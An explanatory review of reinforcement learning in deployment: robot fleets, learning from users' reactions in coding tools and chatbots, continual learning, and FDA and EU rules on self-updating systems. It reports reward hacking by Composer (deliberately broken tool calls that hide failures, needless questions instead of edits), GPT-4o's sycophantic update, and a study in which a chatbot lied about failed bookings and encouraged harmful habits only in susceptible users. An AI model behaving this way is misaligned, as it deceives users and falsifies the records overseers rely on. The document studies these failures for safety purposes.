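The results of such comparisons depend a good deal on the tasks and on who runs them. *UniIntervene* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported that its method had 8.6% higher average success than HIL-SERL, but the two methods tied in the later comparison. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that AutoSERL reached 100% success at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, but AutoSERL came last in the later comparison. The fall in human control is much larger than these discrepancies and appears in both comparisons that measured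 it.

The new method still used assistance, nearly all of it automatic, in more than half of its training steps. On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed all assistance, the robot never succeeded in the same training time. It also never succeeded when they removed only the hand-structured program. People had shifted their work from controlling the robot to preparing for its training, though they could still override it and did so mostly during its early, clumsy attempts.

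Longer tasks still rely on experts. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a general robot model that learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso from its own attempts and expert corrections. Between rounds of practice, engineers retrained it on all the data collected so far. On espresso and varied laundry, this more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour and more than halved its failure rate. The training counted every human correction as a good action, although the developers acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently and can't teach subtle qualities such as speed.

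A fleet can spread practice over many robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared one policy. People reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure, and the policy learned to imitate successful stretches that resembled the moments before a failure. The updates use supervised learning on the robots' own attempts, so this is still direct use of real-world experience. On robots that had contributed no data, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials across five tasks, with 120 trials per task. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

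With only eight robots, learning left the policy worse than it started at packing phones and assembling a stool. A rule that accepts updates only with high confidence would have rejected those versions. With 120 trials and δ at 5%, the margin for chance is about 11 percentage points, if the starting success rate is treated as exact. The largest fleets' gains exceed this margin on four tasks, though barely for the stool, where success rose by 11.7 points. For arranging flowers, the policy already succeeded in 98.3% of trials, and the improvement was one more success in 120 trials.

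## Learning from users' reactions

The robot fleets needed people to reset the scenes and mark each attempt as a success or failure. Users of a software product fill both roles in the course of using it. They keep bringing new tasks, and they accept, correct, complain about or ignore its output. A company that turns these reactions into rewards can train in the real setting without a model of the user.

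### Why companies want this data

Cursor trains Composer, its software-engineering model, in sandboxes that copy the product's machines but not its users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's own account from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call the user the hardest part of the setting to simulate. Even a perfect copy of a customer's computer wouldn't show what the customer meant by a vague request. Engineers can train a second model to imitate users, but its errors add to the reality gap.

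Feedback is also plentiful. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor's code-completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day. At 300 samples a day, the cooling plant would need over 3,600 years to produce that many samples.

Chatbot users can say how they want an answer changed, for example by asking for a shorter one with more figures, which gives the developer more information than a thumbs-down. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages repeated a request with a correction or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% were corrections.

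Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from such messages without any ratings. Their method computes the probability of each word in the model's answer twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation before the answer, y<sub>i</sub> is the answer's i-th word (or part of a word), y<sub><i</sub> is everything before it in the answer, and o is the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. If an unnecessary word had a probability of 60% before the objection and 15% after it, its score is log 0.25, or about −1.4. Training then makes that word less likely in similar places.

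An 8-billion-parameter model's score on a common test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on 14,000 real conversations. A smaller model improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. This was offline learning, because other models had written the answers in those conversations. The team also tested whether a model could adapt continually to individuals, but only with simulated users. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that developers waste what their models experience in deployment, but they tested their method only on two text-based games. The best-documented cases of live learning from users come from coding products.

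### What a reaction leaves out

Clicks, acceptances and ratings are proxies for benefit to the user, and higher scores do not always mean more benefit. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept 60% of one-word suggestions, which save a second each, and 20% of ten-line suggestions, which save a minute each. The short suggestions are accepted three times as often but save an average of 0.6 seconds per suggestion shown, compared with 12 seconds for the long ones. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code.

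*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system that waits even longer. When a developer asks for help with a gap in the code, the system tracks that gap until the developer moves on, then treats whatever is left there as the right answer. Training on these answers raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. Code that a professional has kept is probably better evidence of benefit than a keystroke, but it may still contain an unnoticed bug.

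*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why users' feedback can mislead. People like answers that agree with them. They rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they often can't see what the system did on their behalf. A few may give false ratings on purpose. Waiting longer before measuring helps with delayed consequences, but it doesn't correct for users' preference for agreement.

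### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. A wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

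$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion whenever the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

Training uses a policy gradient method, which changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ in the direction that raises the average reward J:

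$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

Training makes actions that earned a positive reward R more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely. The average is over actions that the current policy takes, so every update makes the existing data out of date. This is why Cursor replaced the model every 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers worked as much as before, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was therefore fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of the old model's 100 suggestions and rejected 75, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79 and reject about 54.

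### Composer and its two loopholes

Cursor now applies similar training to Composer, which carries out whole tasks instead of completing lines of code. Cursor records how users respond and converts billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

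In live comparisons with an earlier version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains. If the percentages are relative and users had previously complained after 10% of responses, they would now complain after about 9.7%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The edit and follow-up figures also measure the same kind of reaction that the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code got better.

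Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking, where a model earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Composer issues tool calls, which are commands that read a file or run a program. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Simple rewards show why, although Cursor has not published its own. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. An example with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the policy gradient, and neither does a discarded one, so an invalid call in effect earns 0. A real attempt with a chance of success p earns on average

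$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

This is below 0 whenever p is less than one half, so on those tasks the model does better by producing invalid output. Training can teach the model to do this without ever rewarding a broken call. Each failed attempt makes such attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, other outputs, including broken calls, become more likely.

The loophole also inflates the recorded success rate. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance on each of another 50. If it attempts all 100, it completes 55 on average. If it breaks its calls on the harder 50, it completes only 40 on average, but the recorded success rate rises from 55% to 80% because the records contain only the easier tasks.

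Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples with a reward of −1, which makes a real attempt better whenever it has any chance of success. Cursor Tab also gives 0 for making no suggestion, but it does so deliberately, because that is often the most helpful response to a programmer who is typing, whereas a broken call doesn't help a user who has asked for a finished task.

The other loophole was harder to close. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was unclear, but the reward function never penalised it for asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

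Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for broken calls and missing edits, but less so when users are pleased with a bad result, because they won't complain about it.

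### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

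A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer earns more reward. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 1. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the frank answer earns 0.76 and the flattering one 0.72. At 40%, the frank answer earns 0.68 and the flattering one 0.76.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead based on the users' reactions. The live comparison couldn't provide an independent check because it largely measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had encouraged answers that users liked.

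By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The company then promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the model scores well on other measures.

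OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The case is still good evidence that a popular update can be bad. It also partly supports Jackson and colleagues, since public use exposed within days what the tests had missed.

### Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

Besides learning to flatter users, a model might learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams and colleagues tested this with language models as simulated users. In each round, a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to them, received positive or negative ratings and trained on the results. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations tested.

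The chatbot's behavior changed within a few rounds of training. In one situation, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to return to a harmful habit, such as drug use, rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them, and it learned to do so.

At first every simulated user gave such feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. The team therefore reduced the share to 2% and gave those users background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while treating the rest properly. It could learn to do this because the descriptions indicated what each user would reward. Paid raters usually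 give a model no such clues about themselves, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

This kind of selective harm is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible and a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none of them involves a susceptible user. Otherwise, the reviewer will typically see one, two or three bad answers, which could look like stray mistakes. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

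Two remedies were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it removed the false confirmations and left the model steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

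The experiment shows that a model can learn from ratings to target people, but not how often this happens in a real product. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible, and they acknowledge that some of the situations are unrealistic. They did not experiment on real users because of the cost and ethical problems. They also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one model. But these models are small by 2026 standards, and the training covered only one or two turns of conversation.

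### Do recommenders change what people want?

A recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles a user sees, has many more turns in which to influence someone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that one trained by reinforcement learning could learn to change people's opinions because this leads to more clicks later. They reason that a user's clicks depend partly on opinions the system can't observe, and that recommendations can change those opinions, so a system that maximises future clicks has an incentive to change them in whatever way increases clicks. It could learn to do this from experience of which sequences of recommendations work best, without any concept of an opinion.

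How far ahead a system plans can change what it recommends. Suppose balanced recommendations get 0.5 clicks per step indefinitely, while extreme ones get only 0.2 per step for the first three steps, then 0.8 per step once the user has come to like them. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the discounted sum of clicks is 5 for balanced recommendations and about 6.4 for extreme ones, so the system favors the extreme ones. With γ at 0.3, the sums are about 0.71 and 0.31, so a short-sighted system keeps the recommendations balanced.

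Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a small simulation of political content. Q-learning consistently learned to polarise the simulated users early to satisfy them more reliably later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a different simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their short-sighted recommender also pushed users' preferences towards one point, though less strongly. A low discount factor therefore removes the incentive to plan such changes but doesn't prevent them.

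Both simulations assume that recommendations change preferences, so they can't establish how much this happens in reality. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had measured it. Experiments on YouTube suggest that the effect on political views is small, at least in the short term. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and gave some of them one-sided recommendations, which had only limited effects. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, reports on another study, which found that users who followed recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually watch.

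These results count against the popular belief that recommendations quickly radicalise people, but they don't test the whole claim. Participants in Liu, Hu and colleagues' experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, whereas a recommender can learn from the same person for years. What people watch is also different from what they come to want. A system might change non-political tastes too, such as a taste for short videos.

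*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment that followed both users and the recommender for longer. To discourage late-night use, a short-video platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Randomly chosen users exposed to the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Their use remained higher for weeks after the platform stopped ranking the videos higher.

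Luo, Yao and Zhang explain this as accidental exploration. The recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and got little data to correct the mistake. The campaign, which was meant to get people to go to bed, supplied that data, and the recommender then showed more of this content. On this account, it discovered a preference that already existed. Random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation rests on patterns in the platform's logs, and repeated exposure may also have created some of the interest. Under either explanation, the recommender learned from the campaign how to keep people watching.

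The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the original claim. Recommenders learn from reactions that their own choices produce, and simulated recommenders learn to change users' preferences when doing so increases their reward. No study described here shows a deployed recommender learning to do this.

### What simulated users can reveal

These failures are much easier to find with simulated users, because researchers know the truth about each user. Williams and colleagues knew which users were susceptible and that the booking had failed. Kasirzadeh and Evans could read their simulated users' opinions directly. A company with real users sees mostly clicks and messages, and a manipulated user's clicks can look the same as a satisfied user's.

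| Failure | Could a simulator reveal it? | What real use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool calls | Yes, if it discards invalid examples as the live system does | Exposes faults in the live data system that a separate test system might lack |
| Questions instead of edits | Only if simulated users answer questions and lose patience | Shows how many questions people find useful |
| Flattery | Yes, if some simulated users reward it and a separate measure detects it | Shows how strongly real ratings favour it |
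| Targeting susceptible users | Yes, and more easily than in real use | Shows how common such users are and what reveals them |
| Changing preferences | Yes, but only under an assumed rule for how preferences change | Measures the size of the effect, if researchers follow people for long enough |
| More late-night use after sleep reminders | Probably not, if earlier records contained few such videos | Provided the reactions that the records lacked |

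A simulator is therefore well suited to testing a reward before release. Engineers can add a few gullible, impatient or vain users to the simulator and train the model with them. If the model learns to deceive them, the reward has a weakness, even if such people are rare. As with simulated borrowers, finding no deception is weaker evidence about the reward.

Carroll and colleagues propose a method that depends less on which users the engineers imagine. Developers would use records of past users to train a model of how preferences change. Before releasing a new recommender, they would use the model to predict its effect on preferences and compare that with the predicted effect of random recommendations. If a user would value an item at 0.9 after months with the new recommender but at 0.4 after months of random recommendations, the difference of 0.5 counts as a warning. In simulation, the method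 predicted preference changes almost as well as if it had known the true rule governing them.

On real platforms, it would depend on records from many different recommenders. Before its campaign, the video platform had recorded few reactions to celebrity videos from the users whose interest the recommender had underestimated, so a user model trained on those records would probably have repeated the mistake.

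## Whether a deployed system should keep learning

Records of past users go out of date, and so does a policy trained on them. Drift is any change in the real setting after release that makes a frozen policy less suitable. For example, a cooling controller suits its plant less well once the heat exchangers have clogged. Developers can retrain the policy periodically or let it keep learning. Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning.

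### The case for never stopping

The argument has three premises:

1. The world is too complex for the agent. No policy that it can represent, or find with the data and computing power it has, is best in every situation.
2. The world keeps changing after release.
3. The agent still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing.

If all three hold, an agent that settles on one policy misses improvements it could have learned from the reward, so the best agent never stops learning.

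The usual theory of reinforcement learning hides this conclusion because it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state. A best policy then exists, and learning can end once the agent finds it. Behdin and colleagues instead let the next observation o depend on everything that has happened so far:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

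The history h<sub>t</sub> gets longer at every step, so the agent never faces the same situation twice and can't reset the world to try again. This is more realistic than assuming that situations recur, but Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard proofs that learning methods converge on good policies rely on that simpler assumption. Describing the world this way therefore strengthens the case for continued learning but removes much of the assurance that it will work.

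The first premise is false for some tasks. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, and a program that plays it perfectly has nothing left to learn. The premise is plausible for roads, markets and people, but we can't infer from it how much a frozen policy loses. Behdin and colleagues accept that an agent could count as having stopped learning if it stays very close to one policy, because many applications have a range of acceptable performance. If a frozen cooling controller stays within 1% of the best possible energy use, its owner has little reason to let it experiment.

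The agents that a company can build also fall short of the best possible agent. Behdin and colleagues cite evidence that Adam and RMSProp, two of the most widely used training algorithms, adjust their learning rates poorly in a simple problem that never stops changing. A badly designed learner could do worse than a frozen policy even where an ideal learner would do better.

Their own experiment is a small simulation called Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there while friction at the hinge grows. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, and another used frozen copies of the first agent's policy, saved every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learner when friction stayed constant, but they got worse when it grew because they had never learned to push hard enough. The team saw the same trend across 30 runs.

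The simulation shows how drift harms a frozen policy, but its conditions are unusually favourable to one that keeps learning. The reward is always correct, the friction grows fairly steadily, and a fallen rod hurts nobody. The frozen copies were also never trained on a rustier hinge. Training over a range of frictions, as in parameter randomisation, might have prepared them for it.

### Four sources of drift

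Behdin and colleagues name four ways in which the world changes after release. Learning does not help equally with all of them.

| Source of change | Example | Limit on what learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommender changes what its users like | Later rewards partly measure the change that the agent caused |
| Outside conditions | Seasons, worn machinery, new competitors | The agent has to learn faster than conditions change |
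| New goals | A company adds a safety limit | Someone has to rewrite the reward first |
| New situations | A rare event that no training covered | The agent has to live through the event to learn from it |

The argument for continued learning is strongest when outside conditions change, such as when a robot's joints rust. Joints wear out whatever the policy does, and the robot can measure whether its arm still reaches the right place. The argument is weaker when the goal changes, because an agent that keeps learning from the old reward only gets better at the old goal.

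The argument about new situations depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Behdin and colleagues warn of "black swans", rare and very harmful events that an agent may treat as impossible. The agent may learn little from one such event. A frozen policy is no better prepared, but a fixed limit or a backup controller may protect against the event.

### Whether the reward deserves trust

The argument depends on the third premise, and Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to settings where the reward exists and can be trusted. For example, instruments in a factory can score everything a robot vacuum cleaner does, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback. A worn sensor can also give false readings, which corrupt what the robot learns. An agent can train a model to fill in missing rewards, but Behdin and colleagues concede that the known guarantees for this approach do not extend to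 their more general setting.

Behdin and colleagues then list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback that companies fail to use. This is the weakest step in their argument. Accurate feedback, such as a click count, can still be a poor measure of benefit, as Composer's needless questions and GPT-4o's flattery showed. The problem is worse for recommenders, which they also use as an example of how an agent's actions change people. If a recommender has changed what its users like, their clicks are no longer independent evidence that it serves them well.

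A flawed reward also matters more when learning continues. A frozen policy trained on it has a fixed flaw that people can look for and correct, but a policy that is still learning keeps adapting to the flawed reward, so the harm can grow while the measured score improves. This risk is smaller where the reward physically measures what people want, such as whether a part fits. An energy meter does this only partly, because it does not register whether the people in the building are too hot.

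### How often engineers would have to retrain

Suppose the reward is sound and drift costs a frozen policy 1 point of performance a week. Engineers retrain it every T weeks, which restores it completely. The loss then grows from 0 to T points between one retraining and the next, and its average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T t\,dt = \frac{T}{2}$$

If engineers retrain a frozen policy every T weeks, it loses T/2 points on average. A learner that steadily loses 2 points therefore does better only if they retrain less often than every four weeks. With quarterly retraining, the frozen policy loses 6.5 points on average, far more than the learner, but with retraining every two weeks it loses only 1.

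In the long run, the learner's performance falls short because it lags behind the changes and has to explore. Suppose it closes half of the remaining gap at the end of each week. The gap then falls from 2 points to 1 and grows back to 2 during the next week, so it averages 1.5 points. If exploration lowers performance by another 0.5 points, the total shortfall averages 2 points.

Faster drift shortens the break-even interval only a little, because it also increases the learner's lag. If drift doubles to 2 points a week, the frozen policy's average loss doubles to T, but the learner's loss also rises, to 3.5 points. The break-even interval therefore falls from 4 weeks to 3.5. If drift slows to 0.1 points a week, the learner loses 0.65 points and the frozen policy T/20, so the break-even interval rises to 13 weeks. If nothing changes, the learner still loses 0.5 points to exploration and the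 frozen policy loses nothing.

The calculation leaves out the cost of retraining. If each retraining costs as much as losing c points for a week, the average cost is

$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{c}{T}$$

When c is 8, the best schedule is every four weeks, with a loss of 4 points. The learner loses 2 points, which is less than under any schedule. In general, the lowest loss under a schedule is √(2c), so this learner does better whenever c is above 2.

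The calculation also leaves out bad updates. Suppose the learner updates daily, 1 update in 100 is bad, and a bad update lowers performance by 50 points until engineers undo it. If they take a week to notice, bad updates add an average loss of 3.5 points, and the learner's total loss of 5.5 points is worse than that of the best retraining schedule. If they notice within a day, bad updates add only 0.5 points, and the learner does better than the schedule again. The choice can therefore depend more on how fast the developer detects a fault than on how fast the world drifts.

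The average also hides whether 50 lost points mean a higher electricity bill or an injured patient.

### Testing a policy that keeps changing

The main argument for freezing a policy is that the version in use stays the same as the version tested, so evidence about it accumulates. Each update can invalidate that evidence. A trial that enrolled 40 patients a day would take 300 days to enroll 12,000. A policy that updated daily would go through 300 versions in that time, and the trial's result would describe their average rather than the final version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the same concern about medical software, which could come to differ from the version the regulator reviewed if it kept learning.

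Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing is not a safe alternative. In a changing world, a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They see research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation, and they suggest that a learner could adapt to new safety rules without starting from scratch.

A test result describes a policy in a particular setting, so a change in the setting can invalidate it just as a change in the policy can. Any resulting decline in performance may go unnoticed. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

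The rest of the reply is weaker. Human intervention has risks, but it is also when someone examines the new version. The safety research that Behdin and colleagues cite includes conservative Q-learning, an offline method that does not require learning after release. A new safety limit has to hold from the day it takes effect, and a system that is still learning may break it many times before it adapts. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learning system goes wrong. The owner of a frozen policy could use the same monitoring to decide when to retrain it. The reply therefore does not show that continued learning would be safer, although it does show that a frozen policy needs monitoring.

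Gazi and colleagues describe a middle course for systems that interact with people. The algorithm learns during each deployment, and people analyse the data and redesign the algorithm between deployments, which is roughly how Oralytics worked. The phases can overlap, so a team might study the data up to March while the algorithm keeps running in April. This lets the system adjust to individuals from day to day and gives people regular opportunities to reconsider the reward and the design.

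### Lyft's matching system

Lyft's system for matching riders with drivers, described in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), is the best-documented large system that learns continuously. Every few seconds, it collects all waiting riders and available drivers and decides which to pair. Sending the nearest driver to each rider in turn can waste driving time. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from the first rider and driver B is 2 minutes away. A minute later, a second rider appears who is 10 minutes from A and 5 from B. Sending B to the first rider and A to the second takes 12 minutes of driving in total, while the opposite assignment takes 8.

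A trip also moves the driver, which affects later riders. The system therefore estimates V(s), the amount that a driver in a given place at a given time can expect to earn over the next few hours. It rates a possible match by how much the match adds to those earnings:

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^d V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, d the length of the trip and s′ the destination. Suppose a driver's current position is worth $40. If we ignore cancellations and discounting, a $25 trip to a suburb worth $20 adds $5, while a $15 trip to a busy centre worth $45 adds $20. The system ranks the cheaper trip higher because it takes the driver where more riders are waiting.

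The system learns by correcting V after each match, as in the Q-learning update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the trip to the centre raises the estimate for the starting position from $40 to $42. When a driver sits idle, the estimate falls slightly. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's, and they came back down a few days later.

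Lyft began the project in early 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted the patterns of supply and demand that its algorithms relied on. The company had simulators, but Azagirre and colleagues considered them too imperfect to show whether the new method worked. An ordinary experiment, with half of the users on each method, would not have shown this either, because both groups would share the same drivers. If the new method spread drivers better across a city, users on the old method would benefit too.

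Lyft switched whole regions between the old method and the new one. It chose the method for some time blocks at random, used the other method in the neighbouring block, and reversed the pattern the following week. The effects took two to three hours to settle because the algorithm can move drivers only by giving them trips. Each block therefore had to last more than four hours, and Lyft needed a longer experiment to collect enough blocks. Lyft also discarded the data from just before and after each switch.

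The experiment ran for a month in 2021 in all of Lyft's markets. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated, using its own models, that the change would increase revenue by more than $30 million a year. It then introduced the system everywhere.

These are strong results for the new system as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of continual learning. The old method considered only the immediate match, while the new one both planned ahead and updated its estimates live. Earlier systems at other companies planned ahead with estimates that stayed fixed for perhaps a week. Comparing live estimates with week-old ones would measure the benefit of continual learning, but Azagirre and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

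Lyft's case also meets the conditions for continual learning unusually well. A completed trip is easy to verify, a bad match usually delays someone by a few minutes, and new evidence arrives constantly. The system updates only its estimates of what each place and time is worth, while the rule for turning those estimates into matches stays the same. Lyft chose to calculate the estimates as a simple sum of factors because it considered a deep neural network too opaque for such an important job. Even so, an early version did not account for some details of the market and recommended poor matches in a substantial number of cases.

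### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device regulators have adopted a similar idea, approving the limits of a change before it happens. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device.

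The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts of a plan. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, including the results a new version has to achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, the maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain it on data from new patients and release a new version only if it avoids low blood sugar at least as well as the current one.

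The FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, explicitly covers software that updates itself automatically, so it doesn't prohibit continued learning. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but the law behind it is binding. A manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally be breaking the law, and the FDA could seize the device.

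An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how a plan works. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers retrained it and tested it on a locked dataset from patients who were not in the training data. They also checked that it was no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients.

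This procedure suits a program that classifies scans, because the correct answer for a stored scan doesn't depend on what the program does. It would be harder to apply to an agent that chooses treatments, because testing a new treatment policy on stored records has all the problems of off-policy evaluation.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers consider this a missed opportunity but could not identify the reasons. *AEGIS* adds that manufacturers generally lock their AI models once a device is on the market, and that even a change within an approved plan needs controlled testing. Medical software that adjusts itself from day to day remains rare, although the rules allow it.

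### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, employment and credit. Under Article 43, any "substantial modification" to a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

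Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a hospital program flags patients who are likely to get worse, and doctors treat them early, so most recover. If the program learns from these results without accounting for the treatment, it may rate similar patients as low-risk and stop flagging them.

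These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how precisely a provider has to describe future changes to qualify for the European exception. The exception might cover almost any update if a plan to "retrain on new data" is enough, but it would cover very few if the plan has to list every change. Medical devices also have to comply with a separate regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may currently trigger a new assessment, and that the paperwork and cost often lead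 manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would introduce change plans for medical devices too, but only for changes that the manufacturer can predict at the time of its application.

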